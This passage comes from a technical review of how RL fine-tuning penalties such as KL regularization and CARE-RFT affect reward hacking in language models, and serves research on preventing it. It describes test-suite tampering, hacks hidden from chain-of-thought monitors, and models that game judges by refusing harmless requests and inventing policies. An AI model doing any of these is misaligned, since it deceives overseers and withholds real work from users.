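| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.040 | 0.073 | 0.076 | 0.112 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 0.146 | 0.338 | 0.412 | 0.424 |

On the first two models, most of ETR's gain over GRPO remains after accounting for the wider fixed range, but on Qwen2.5-7B-Math the wider range alone produced 0.074 of the 0.086 improvement. The comparison is not quite even, because ETR's range for right answers in mixed groups runs from 0.28 to 0.38, which is always at least as loose as the wide baseline. A fixed range of about 0.35 would be a better control. It might do badly, though, because at a fixed 0.28 entropy already swung widely and kept rising late in training, while under ETR it fell at first and then recovered.

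When Zhang and colleagues reversed the adjustment, widening the range for wrong answers and narrowing it for right ones, performance dropped well below ETR's. They explain that raising a right token's probability is a focused change, whereas lowering a wrong token's probability spreads the freed probability over the rest of the vocabulary, including irrelevant tokens. Removing the advantage term also hurt performance more than removing the term for evenly split groups.

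These results make a good case for loosening the constraint on rare successes when answers are graded against an answer key. Qwen3-8B-Base also scored higher on science and planning questions outside the training domain, which suggests it learned more than a narrow trick. But none of the runs used a grader with a known flaw, and Zhang and colleagues did not test open-ended tasks, where grading is less certain.

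### ADRPO's claim to prevent reward hacking

Fan and colleagues go further and present ADRPO as a defence against reward hacking. Their experiments cover images, text and audio. The strength of this evidence depends on whether they scored the results with anything other than the training reward.

The image experiments provide the best test. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3, a 2-billion-parameter image generator, using the CLIP score, which rates how well a picture matches its prompt. They set β₀ to 1, capped the advantage at ±1, and penalized the squared difference between the new and original models' outputs during generation. Four other automatic scores played no part in training. BLIP also measures the match to the prompt, another score predicts visual appeal, and ImageReward and PickScore predict human preferences.

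| Score | Original model | Fixed penalty (ORW-CFM-W2) | ADRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score, used in training | 29.27 | 31.42 | 32.97 |
| Visual appeal | 5.53 | 5.29 | 6.27 |
| BLIP | 0.501 | 0.542 | 0.567 |
| ImageReward | 0.97 | 1.22 | 1.61 |
| PickScore | 20.81 | 20.97 | 22.78 |
| Diversity | 5.08 | 3.86 | 5.13 |

All four held-out scores rose under ADRPO. Under the fixed-penalty method, visual appeal fell below its starting value while the training score rose, which is a typical sign of overoptimization. Crude exploitation of the CLIP score would probably not have improved all four held-out scores, so their rise is evidence in ADRPO's favour.

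It is weaker evidence about the adaptive penalty itself, because ADRPO also changes the reward term for images. ADRPO pushes the model away from below-average pictures, whereas ORW-CFM-W2 only gives them less weight. Fan and colleagues did not test the new reward term with a fixed penalty, so either change could have produced the gain. They also took training and test prompts from the same benchmark, DrawBench, and measured diversity using CLIP, the model that supplied the reward. No human raters checked the pictures.

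The text experiments do not test the claim. Fan and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen2-0.5B and Qwen3-0.6B, against a learned reward model, then graded them with the same reward model. They held out a tenth of the 2,000 prompts, which tests whether the score carries over to new prompts but not whether a higher score means better answers, so a model that had learned to exploit the reward model would pass. The headline result, a final reward five times GRPO's on Qwen3, is also hard to interpret. The reward model was trained on pairwise comparisons, so only differences between its scores are meaningful, and adding a constant to every score would change the ratio but not those differences.

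For audio, Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on questions about sound clips, rewarding the correct option and the required format, then graded it independently on a separate benchmark, MMAU. Accuracy was 68.6 per cent before training, 74.2 with GRPO and 76.0 with ADRPO. The two methods differ by 18 questions out of 1,000, not much more than sampling error. Nearly all of ADRPO's gain over GRPO came from environmental sounds, and its music score was slightly lower. Multiple-choice rewards also show the weakness of using advantage as a guide, because a model guessing among four options gets about two answers in eight right, and ADRPO then switches off the penalty on both lucky guesses.

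Varying the cap gives some evidence on how far to loosen the penalty. Doubling it to ±0.08 makes the weight −0.04 for right answers. That raised accuracy on environmental sounds to 84.1 per cent but lowered speech accuracy from 76.0 to 73.6, below GRPO's 74.8. Fan and colleagues attribute the loss of generality to "excessive negative regularization". Halving the cap, which keeps half the penalty on right answers, gave 76.1 per cent overall, so removing that penalty entirely gained nothing measurable over halving it.

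### Other ways to use the advantage

In a later clipping method, GAPO, the upper limit falls steadily as successes become more common, so rare successes get more room than common ones. In *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the policy's probabilities move fastest on rare right answers, which therefore hit a fixed limit first. With groups of eight and the usual token-level settings, GAPO's upper range is 0.28 for one success, 0.21 for seven and 0.20 for eight.

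Unlike ETR, GAPO never exceeds the range of its wide baseline, and differs from it only by tightening the limit on common successes. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a version of GAPO that clips whole answers scored 17.9 per cent on the hard AIME 2024 problems, compared with 16.2 for the fixed wide limit and 15.3 for a fixed narrow one. The average over six benchmarks barely changed, from 37.7 with the wide limit to 37.9, and accuracy on the easier AMC problems fell from 55.3 to 53.4. In a coding run, where test suites supplied the reward, GAPO raised the score on the separate LiveCodeBench benchmark from 22.4 to 24.8. Evidently, a model can improve on hard problems without looser limits on behaviour that already succeeds regularly, which is where CARE-RFT relaxes its constraint most.

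Other researchers reject the idea that a stronger reward should allow a larger change. In *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) multiply their penalty by the size of the advantage, so the penalty and the reward balance at the same point whatever the advantage. If the allowed shift is 0.2, a token that had a probability of 0.3 when the policy wrote the answer settles at 0.5 whether its advantage is 0.38 or 2.65. Yao and colleagues report that the weighting is needed to keep this boundary independent of the reward's scale. Their penalty measures the change since the answer was sampled, so, like clipping, it doesn't limit total drift from the reference. In *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) vary the limit by a token's position and the drift accumulated before it, without using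 the advantage.

*EXPO* (Lin, Gong and colleagues, 2026) bases the penalty weight on accuracy across a whole batch of 256 questions. The weight is half the base value of β when every answer fails, on the view that the reference is then a poor guide. It rises to 0.88 of the base value when every answer succeeds, to preserve what the model has learned. A hack that spread across many questions would therefore strengthen the penalty, while one confined to a few would hardly affect it. On Qwen3-8B-Base, this change alone raised the share of problems solved in at least one of 32 attempts from 74.0 to 75.2 per cent. But the weight always stays below the 0.02 used in the GRPO baseline, so a weaker penalty overall could explain the gain. A GRPO run with β fixed at about 0.014 would test that.

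## What a capped penalty lets through, and what the ordinary penalty stopped

None of the experiments described so far used a grader with a known flaw, but a worked example can still show how much protection a developer gives up by capping the penalty as CARE-RFT does.

### One decisive choice

Suppose a coding model's reward is the share of tests that its program passes. Its honest programs score 0.7, and a hack that tampers with the test suite scores 1.0. A single token determines whether the model writes an honest program or the hack. The reference model begins the hack one time in a million, and β is 0.04.

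Under the ordinary reverse KL penalty, the best policy is the reference policy reweighted by exp(reward/β), as *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives. The hack scores 0.3 more than honest work and β is 0.04, so the hack's odds grow by a factor of e^(0.3/0.04), about 1,800. The reference policy uses the hack one time in a million, so the best policy uses it about 0.2 per cent of the time.

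Under CARE-RFT's penalty with α at 0.8, the best policy uses the hack more than 99.9 per cent of the time. The penalty's pull on the hack is capped, so it doesn't balance the reward until the honest option's probability has fallen to a twenty-thousandth of its reference value.

Comparing the reward gained with the penalty gives the same answer more simply. Switching entirely to the hack gains 0.3 in reward. Under reverse KL, the penalty for switching is 0.04 × log(1,000,000), or 0.55, which is more than the gain. Under CARE-RFT, it is only 0.04 × 0.223, or 0.009. Spreading the hack over many slightly unusual tokens would not change the outcome, because the skewed divergence is never more than a fifth of the ordinary one when α is 0.8. The penalty would therefore be at most 0.11, well below the gain.

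Now suppose the rare option is a correct step in a proof, one that the reference model almost never takes, and that it deserves its score of 1.0. The numbers stay the same, so the ordinary penalty holds this discovery at 0.2 per cent and CARE-RFT's penalty lets it become dominant. Li and colleagues designed the ceiling for exactly this case, and they are right that the ordinary penalty gets in the way, but neither penalty can distinguish a discovery from an exploit.

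Whether loosening the penalty helps depends on how many of the rare high-scoring behaviours are genuine discoveries. If the hack is worth nothing, loosening the penalty on it loses 0.7 of true value, while loosening it on a discovery gains 0.3. Loosening therefore increases true value on average only if fewer than 30 per cent of such behaviours are hacks.

The probability that the reference model produces the hack matters as much as the penalty's shape. The next table varies this probability and keeps the rewards and β the same.

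| Reference probability of the hack | Use at the optimum, reverse KL | Use at the optimum, CARE-RFT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.2% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.8% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 15% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 64% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 95% | over 99.9% |

If the reference model already hacks 1 per cent of the time, the trained model hacks about 95 per cent of the time under the ordinary penalty, and capping the penalty raises that only slightly. Loosening the penalty matters for hacks that are very unlikely under the reference model.

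### Why a real run may end somewhere else

These percentages describe an optimum, which a training run may not reach because the policy has to produce a hack before the reward can reinforce it. A run that samples 8,192 answers per step would at first produce a one-in-a-million hack about once every 122 steps on average, and a one-in-ten-thousand hack about once every 1.2 steps. A short run might never learn the rarer hack under either penalty.

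The ordinary penalty can also be much weaker than the textbook formula suggests. When a group contains both the hack and honest programs, plain GRPO's division by the standard deviation widens the reward gap between them from 0.3 to at least 2. This raises the exponent from 7.5 to at least 50. An exponent of 13.8 is already enough to bring a one-in-a-million hack to even odds, so the ordinary penalty at a β of 0.04 would not stop the hack once the policy had found it.

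The biased gradient in many GRPO implementations has a similar effect. With it, training would settle with the hack at about 87 per cent even at the raw gap of 0.3. If Li and colleagues' baseline had either feature, the ordinary penalty in their runs offered less protection than the example suggests, so CARE-RFT removed less protection.

DeepSeek has since changed both features. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), its report on a later model, defines the advantage as the reward minus the group mean, without the division, and restores the missing weight in the penalty's gradient. The stated reason was stability. The old gradient put extremely large weights on tokens that had become much less likely than under the reference model, and the resulting noise degraded the model's output. But the correction also restores the growing pull that CARE-RFT caps.

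The choice of β matters even more. With the raw gap of 0.3 and the textbook penalty, the best policy uses the hack half the time at the reference probabilities below, and more than half the time at higher ones.

| β | Reference probability at which the hack reaches 50% |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 21 |
| 0.04 | 1 in 1,800 |
| 0.02 | 1 in 3.3 million |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10 trillion |
| 0.001 | 1 in 10^130 |

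At a β of 0.001, the optimum includes any hack that a model could conceivably produce. Capping such a small penalty therefore removes no protection at the optimum, although the penalty may still slow the model's progress toward it.

Refreshing the reference model weakens the penalty too. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) shows that the optimum after several rounds, with a fresh reference each time, equals the optimum of a single round with β divided by the number of rounds. A second round at β = 0.04 would raise the probability of the one-in-a-million hack from 0.2 to 77 per cent. Yet when Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, refreshing the reference raised the model's win rate, as judged by a separate and stronger reward model, from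 62.2 to 78.1 per cent. No single weaker β did as well, so the route training takes can evidently matter more than the optimum it is heading for.

### Overoptimization and early stopping

The classic measurements of what a KL penalty prevents come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human judgments are expensive, they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used those labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained language models against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

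The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed this curve:

gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy, and larger proxies trained on more data did better. The curve peaks where log d equals a/b − 1 and returns to its starting level at 2.7 times that value of d, where the KL divergence is 7.4 times as large. A developer who trains well past the peak can therefore lose all the earlier gains while the training score is still rising.

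*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model, so overoptimization is not specific to one algorithm. The paper measured quality by GPT-4's judgments, and the curve's error was half that of a quadratic fit.

Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty made the policy settle sooner, at a point that an unpenalized run would have passed through, so they called its effect "akin to early stopping". At any given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score. They warned that the result might be particularly sensitive to their training settings. Their algorithm also limited the size of each step, which slowed the policy's movement even without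 an explicit penalty.

The ordinary penalty is still useful as a form of early stopping, because it stops the run at a point fixed by β even if no one is measuring true quality. Without the penalty, a developer would need such a measure to find the peak and stop there. A penalty with a low ceiling loses much of this benefit, because further drift can add no more than a small fixed amount to the penalty on each token.

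### What theory says about rare, high rewards

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that even the ordinary penalty can fail completely. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They treat the proxy reward as the true value plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of exceeding a level shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the level rises, some policies earn an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting model, while being no more useful than that model.

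The construction makes extreme errors slightly more common. Suppose the reference model's answers have an error above t with probability 1/t³, and the new policy raises that probability to 1/t. This adds about 1 to the average reward, because an error of at least t now occurs one time in t. The KL divergence from the reference model is about 0.08 when t is 100, 0.013 when t is 1,000 and 0.0017 when t is 10,000. A rarer, more extreme hack therefore gains the same average reward with a smaller KL divergence.

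If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, the result reverses, and true value under the best policy grows without limit as the developer weakens the penalty. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models to see which case applies. Scores from a 7-billion-parameter reward model on 16,000 ordinary model-written answers roughly followed a normal distribution, which has light tails. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The highest-scoring one was so improbable that using it 1 per cent of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise average reward by less than 0.03. The evidence suggests that reward models of that period did not have heavy-tailed errors, although the errors probably aren't independent of true value in practice.

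A reward with an upper limit, such as the share of tests passed, rules out this kind of failure. In Kwa and colleagues' theorem, the reward has to be extreme to outweigh the penalty, because the penalty grows with log r. CARE-RFT's penalty stops growing, so a reward doesn't have to be extreme to outweigh it. In the coding example, a reward advantage of 0.3 was enough.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) make a stronger case for staying near the reference model. They call a reward a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, which plays the same role. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing that proxy makes the true reward lower than under the base policy. They prove a lower bound on how much the true reward improves when training maximizes the proxy minus a suitable penalty for leaving the base policy. The penalty can be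 smaller when the proxy correlates better with the true reward.

Their definition also explains why very rare hacks are dangerous. A developer who checks 10,000 of the reference model's answers has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing a one-in-a-million hack. The proxy can therefore do well in every check on ordinary behaviour and still be wrong about the hack. CARE-RFT relaxes the penalty most for behaviour that has become far more common than in the reference, which is where that correlation is least informative.

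Laidlaw and colleagues recommend the chi-squared divergence, a penalty that grows faster than the KL penalty. It averages r over the policy's behaviour, while reverse KL averages log r. If a policy always hacks and the hack's reference probability falls from 1 per cent to one in a million, the chi-squared divergence grows about ten-thousandfold, from 99 to nearly a million. Reverse KL triples, from 4.6 to 13.8, and the skewed divergence rises only from 0.221 to 0.223.

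They apply the penalty to the situations a policy reaches as well as to its individual actions, because similar actions can lead to very different situations. In simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood-glucose control, and in preference training of a language model, this kind of penalty gave a higher true reward than penalizing actions alone. In some of these settings, they struggled to find any strength for the action-based penalty that prevented hacking and still allowed real improvement. Their results support keeping a policy near the reference, but give less support to the usual method of penalizing only its actions.

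### Recent tests with flawed graders

Results from 2026 differ on how much the ordinary penalty helps. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated Gao and colleagues' design with current models. A large model, gpt-oss-120b, served as the gold standard, and a 14-billion-parameter judge that it had helped train supplied the rewards. The policy, Llama-3.1-8B, learned to exploit the smaller judge. Reward hacking was similar with no KL penalty and with KL weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1.

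The paper's most striking hack appeared in runs without a penalty. With a judge that reasons before scoring, the policy learned to refuse a request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and add a note praising its own refusal. The gold-standard model scored these answers highly. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way won about 90 per cent of comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash on a creative-writing benchmark, where GPT-4.1 was the judge. An ordinary model would very rarely refuse a harmless essay topic this way, so a strong KL penalty might have suppressed the hack.

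Ackermann and colleagues found a large benefit from the penalty in one setting. They trained small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The rewards came from either fixed rules or a 1.5-billion-parameter judge model that was given the right answer. Their own method, gradient regularization, penalizes the size of the training gradient to steer the policy away from narrow peaks in the reward. The table gives true accuracy in per cent.

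| Reward and model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Fixed rules, 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Model judge, 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Model judge, 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

Training the larger model on the judge's reward without a penalty cut its accuracy from 37.5 to 1.9 per cent. With a KL penalty, its accuracy reached 55.5 per cent. In the judge-based runs without a penalty, Ackermann and colleagues saw policies produce excess brackets and made-up HTML tags, which the judge wrongly rewarded. With fixed rules, where the reward was more reliable, the penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by about 8 points and made almost no difference to the larger one. The larger model's results come from single runs, and Ackermann and colleagues tuned the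 penalty for each setting, but a difference of more than 50 points is hard to attribute to chance.

The worked example suggests one way to reconcile the two papers. Strings of stray brackets and invented tags are very unlikely under the reference model, so a KL penalty strongly discourages them. In open-ended writing, there are many ways to raise a judge's score, and a reference model probably already uses some of them fairly often, so the ordinary penalty does little to prevent them. This explanation is a guess, because neither paper measured how likely its hacks were under the reference model.

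### When the penalty hides the hack

Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK government's AI Security Institute reported a different problem in *Preliminary investigation: KL penalties in RL can increase CoT unfaithfulness* (2026), published on the forum LessWrong. They trained 32-billion-parameter models on coding problems that the models could solve honestly less than 2 per cent of the time. The instructions described three weaknesses in the test environment and asked the models not to exploit them. The models learned to exploit them with and without a KL penalty.

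We can infer little about very rare hacks from this result. The instructions described the exploits, which made them much more likely than one in a million, and honest work earned almost no reward. With a reward gap of 1 and the paper's β of 0.02, the best policy would multiply the hack's odds by e^50, which is enough to overcome any plausible reference probability.

The penalty did change what the models wrote before acting. Without it, Olmo-3-32B usually described the hack in its reasoning and then carried it out. In all three repeated runs with the penalty, the reasoning more often looked like an honest attempt at the problem, but the model still went on to hack. Qwen2.5-32B's reasoning failed to match its actions about 70 per cent of the time without a penalty and nearly always with one.

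The mismatch probably arises because the reward reinforces the hack, while the penalty discourages unusual words about hacking. If the model can hack without writing about it first, training can remove the words and keep the hack. When UK AISI applied the penalty only to the final code, the mismatch fell to about half. A small deduction for misleading reasoning almost eliminated it, although training on the reasoning directly might teach a model to satisfy the monitor.

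This is an argument for a looser penalty, since a developer who reads the model's reasoning can catch a hack that the model describes. CARE-RFT's cap would remove most of the penalty's pull against words about hacking once they had become more common, which might leave the reasoning more honest. Nobody appears to have tested this. The models that openly described their hacks also showed about three times as much misaligned behaviour on separate tests as those that did not.

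### What developers use now

Lambert recounts that in early preference training, developers set a target for the KL divergence, and a controller raised β when the policy had drifted too far and lowered it when the policy was too close. Developers then moved to a small fixed β, and many recipes for reasoning models followed *DAPO* in having no penalty. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) notes that removing the penalty allows more exploration but risks letting the policy drift into incoherent or irrelevant text.

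Other developers vary the penalty by subject rather than by the policy's confidence. DeepSeek combined reasoning, tool use and general requests in one stage of training for *DeepSeek-V3.2*, and found that different domains benefited from different penalty strengths. For mathematics, a weak penalty or none could work better. This makes sense if the rewards for mathematics are more reliable than those for general requests, where a reward model scored answers against a list of criteria.

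Where a penalty is still used, it is often tiny. *Euston* (2026), a project to reduce sycophancy in mathematics, sets β at 0.001 and acknowledges that this gives the policy substantial freedom, so it is essential to check the model's general abilities afterwards. The GSM8K training runs in *Target Policy Optimization* also use 0.001. Lambert's own training library still defaults to 0.05, which would stop more hacks than the penalty in the worked example.

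Lambert reports that restraints are returning in another form as models use tools for longer. The new restraints limit how far the policy moves from the version that produced the training answers, because mismatches between the two now cause most of the instability. Like clipping, these limits do not restrict total drift. Developers of closed models rarely publish these details, and UK AISI could not determine whether the leading labs use a KL penalty.

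### How much is there to lose?

One reply to the worked example is that loosening a weak safeguard loses little, which is correct for recipes with no penalty or with a β of 0.001. Liu and colleagues found that the penalty gave no protection with one learned judge even at a β of 0.1, and a penalty with a β of 0.02 did not stop hacks that the instructions had described.

The reply is weaker for CARE-RFT's own setting, where the baseline penalty, in its textbook form, would hold a one-in-a-million hack to a probability of 0.2 per cent. The ordinary penalty also failed mostly in settings where the hack was probably not rare to begin with, or where β was small. In the one case where a KL penalty clearly rescued a training run, the hack was strange text that an ordinary model would seldom write. A ceiling stops the penalty from growing on that kind of behaviour.

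CARE-RFT might still have prevented the collapse in Ackermann and colleagues' experiment, because it strongly resists pushing the probability of the reference model's usual answers to zero. The worked example suggests it would not have done so at a reward gap of 0.3, since the honest option's probability fell to 0.005 per cent before that resistance balanced the reward. Repeating the experiment with CARE-RFT's penalty, at the same β as the ordinary one, would test this directly and inexpensively.

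## How a flawed reward makes a hack common and confident

Designs that loosen the restraint on regularly rewarded behaviour rely on regular reward being evidence of quality. This holds when the grader's mistakes are random, but if the grader makes the same mistake every time, regular reward can be evidence of a hack.

### What a run of passes proves

If a checker passes 90 per cent of correct answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones, and its mistakes are random on every attempt, each pass multiplies by nine the odds that the method behind the answer is sound. Five passes in a row multiply those odds by about 59,000, so a method that keeps earning reward almost certainly works.

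If the checker has a permanent gap, such as a missing test, a hack can get through it every time. Even a thousand passes can't distinguish that hack from correct work that always passes. If honest work sometimes fails, an unbroken run of passes makes the hack more likely. For example, suppose one method in a thousand is a hack that always passes, and the rest are honest methods that pass 60 per cent of the time. A method that passes fourteen times in a row then has a 56 per cent chance of being the hack.

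*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces such gaps to compression. Human goals have many parts and a reward is one number, so very different behaviours can get the same score. In the paper's example, a flawed grader gives a valid proof and a fabricated argument equal marks.

Much of the reassuring evidence about faulty checkers concerns random errors. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, describes a checker by its false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers it passes) and its false-negative rate (the share of correct answers it fails). GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which cancels a constant rate of false passes. Random errors therefore only shrink the learning signal, multiplying it by 1 minus the sum of the two rates. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), randomly passing 10 per cent of wrong answers lowered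 a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score on six benchmarks from 48.4 to 46.8. The paper notes that its analysis of random noise does not cover errors that depend on the particular answer.

Errors in real checkers often depend on the answer. For example, a weak test suite accepts the same wrong program on every attempt, as Zhang (2026) emphasizes in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out that four earlier theoretical models treated checker errors as independent draws. Zhang cites work by Plesner and colleagues in which training tolerated up to 15 per cent random errors with little loss, and controlled arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which systematic false passes could make performance collapse. In the arithmetic experiments, the damage depended on the pattern of errors, not their overall rate.

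### Selecting for the grader's mistakes

The *optimizer's curse* is that the best-scoring option tends to be worse than its score suggests, because choosing the highest score also selects for favourable errors. If a grader scores eight equally good answers with random errors of standard deviation 1, the top score exceeds the true value by 1.42 on average. Scoring the winner again removes the excess, and reward training does something similar by sampling and scoring thousands of answers. But if the grader always overrates one kind of answer by 1.42, the excess reappears every time, and training keeps selecting for that kind of answer.

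The optimizer's curse is closely related to Goodhart's law, which Manheim and Garrabrant divided into four kinds. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) uses this scheme to discuss language models. In regressional Goodhart, as in the optimizer's curse, selecting for a high score also selects for the difference between the score and the goal. In extremal Goodhart, the score tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not at extreme values. This may be what happens in Gao and colleagues' curve, where the gold score falls as the proxy score keeps rising.

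In causal Goodhart, the score and the goal normally go together, but raising the score directly does not advance the goal. Good code usually passes its tests, for example, but editing the tests doesn't improve the code. In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with its own aims learns how the measure works and exploits it. Ulurmak and Kurban warn that symptoms alone do not show which kind is present, because identifying each kind requires evidence of its mechanism. The kind matters here because repeated scoring by the same grader corrects only regressional Goodhart, and only when the errors are random.

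### How a rare hack takes over

A simple model shows how a persistent error can turn a rare hack into the usual behaviour. Suppose each training update multiplies a behaviour's probability by exp(0.1 × its pass rate), then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. The log-odds of the hack, meaning the logarithm of its probability divided by that of honest work, then grow by the same amount at every update:

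change in log-odds = 0.1 × (hack's pass rate − honest pass rate)

In this example, the hack starts as 0.1 per cent of the model's answers and always passes, while honest answers pass 60 per cent of the time. The hack's log-odds start at −6.91 and rise by 0.04 per update. The next table assumes that honest answers that pass are correct and that hacked answers are always wrong.

| Updates | Hack's share | Average reward | Correct answers |
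|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.60 | 60% |
| 100 | 5% | 0.62 | 57% |
| 150 | 29% | 0.72 | 43% |
| 173 | 50% | 0.80 | 30% |
| 200 | 75% | 0.90 | 15% |
| 250 | 96% | 0.98 | 3% |

The average reward barely moves for the first 100 updates, then climbs quickly, which could look like a breakthrough in ability. After 288 updates, the hack's share reaches 99 per cent. If a single token decides between the hack and honest work, the entropy at that token is now 0.06, r for the hack is 990, and nearly every sample earns full reward. By each of these measures, the hack looks like a well-established skill.

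GRPO speeds up the takeover by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a theoretical study of noisy rewards, shows that the gap in average advantage between good and bad answers equals the difference in their pass rates divided by this standard deviation. Here the bad answers pass more often, so they have the higher average advantage. Their lead grows as the rewards vary less, from 0.82 at the start to about 3.1 when the hack's share reaches 96 per cent.

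The hack spreads more slowly as honest programs improve. If honest programs passed 90 per cent of the time, the hack's log-odds would grow a quarter as fast. If they always passed, the log-odds would stop growing in this model, and the hack would keep the share it had already reached.

### When reward rises while correctness falls

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* gives a fuller theory of how hacks grow. It divides answers into correct answers, hacks (wrong answers that the checker accepts) and rejected answers. For simplicity, it assumes that the checker accepts every correct answer. If the checker accepts a share p of all answers, and a share q of those accepted answers are hacks, then correct answers make up p × (1 − q) of all answers.

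A growing share of hacks doesn't always reduce correctness. If p is 0.70 and q is 0.30, 49 per cent of answers are correct. Raising p to 0.80 and q to 0.35 increases correctness to 52 per cent. If q instead rose to 0.45, correctness would fall to 44 per cent for the same average reward. While reward is rising, correctness falls if p times the rate of increase of q exceeds (1 − q) times the rate of increase of p.

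Whether q grows depends on two effects. The first, *hack bias*, comes from the hacks' own contribution to the reward signal. The larger their share of accepted answers, the more each update favours the features that distinguish hacks from correct work. The second, *correctness-to-hack leakage*, arises because all answers share the same model weights. A change that favours correct answers over rejected ones may also favour hacks over correct answers. Leakage can also be negative, which holds hacks back. The growth rate is:

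growth in log-odds of hacks = p × (1 − p) × (leakage + q × D²)

D is the distance between the weight changes that would most quickly raise the log-probabilities of hacks and of correct answers.

In this theory, ordinary gradient training may shift the odds between hacks and correct answers even when both always pass, whereas the simple model leaves those odds unchanged. In the paper's smallest example, which has one answer of each type, the log-odds of the hack change at a rate of (1 − p) × (hack's probability − correct answer's probability), where p is the pass rate. The odds therefore move further toward whichever of the two accepted answers is already more common. Once the checker accepts everything the policy produces, the reward no longer changes these odds, so it cannot restore the correct answers.

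The first experiments used contextual bandits, which are small decision problems with one choice per prompt. In each, the checker initially accepted two thirds of answers. When hacks made up 10 per cent of these, correctness rose throughout training. At 30 per cent, it rose and then fell, and at 50 per cent it fell from the start. The reward rose in all three cases. Even with the same initial share of hacks, varying the features of the rejected answers changed whether and when correctness fell.

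The language-model experiment gave Qwen2-0.5B a table of rules for replacing six digits with twelve. The checker looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the right last two digits and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint was a hack. Supervised training first taught the model all three kinds of answer, then GRPO trained it for 20 rounds with no KL penalty. These are the average results over five runs from one of the paper's two starting mixtures:

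| Training | Accepted | Correct | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| GRPO, all accepted answers audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| GRPO, a quarter of accepted answers audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

With the other mixture, GRPO raised acceptance from 80.5 to 98.8 per cent while correctness fell from 31.2 to 0.5 per cent. In both cases, hacks were more common than correct answers before reward training began, so the experiment measures how quickly an established hack can spread, not how likely a model is to discover one.

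### What the training record cannot reveal

The paper also proves a limit that applies to confidence-based restraints. The proof compares two worlds with the same checker and training run, where the correct answers in one world are the hacks in the other. The checker rewards both kinds of answer equally, so the prompts, answers, rewards, gradients and probabilities are identical in the two worlds. No rule that uses only this record is guaranteed to reduce hacks without reducing correct answers, because an update that reduces only hacks in one world reduces only correct answers in the other.

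Token probability, entropy, r and advantage all come from that record. A rule that uses any of them to loosen the penalty could still work well on a particular task, since the proof concerns a guarantee across every possible assignment of correctness. Knowledge of the task can also rule out one of the two worlds. For example, a programmer who reads the code and finds that it overwrites its own tests has information that the rewards do not contain.

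Audits provided such information in the language-model experiment. The method, projected audit correction, uses the true correctness of some accepted answers to estimate which weight changes make hacks more likely. It removes from this estimate any component that would change how fast acceptance grows, then subtracts the rest from the training update. The aim, which the paper calls *selective control*, is to lower the probability of hacks without lowering that of correct answers.

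Auditing a quarter of accepted answers required an average of 72 correctness labels per run, compared with 293 for full auditing. A simpler version without the projection step reached 98.4 per cent correctness with full auditing, slightly above the projected version. Projection mainly made the improvement faster. After five rounds with full auditing, correctness on a separate set of prompts was 85.0 per cent with projection and 65.6 per cent without it. The audits had no labelling errors and any accepted answer could be sampled, but real audits may not meet either condition.

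### Starting frequency and the time to takeover

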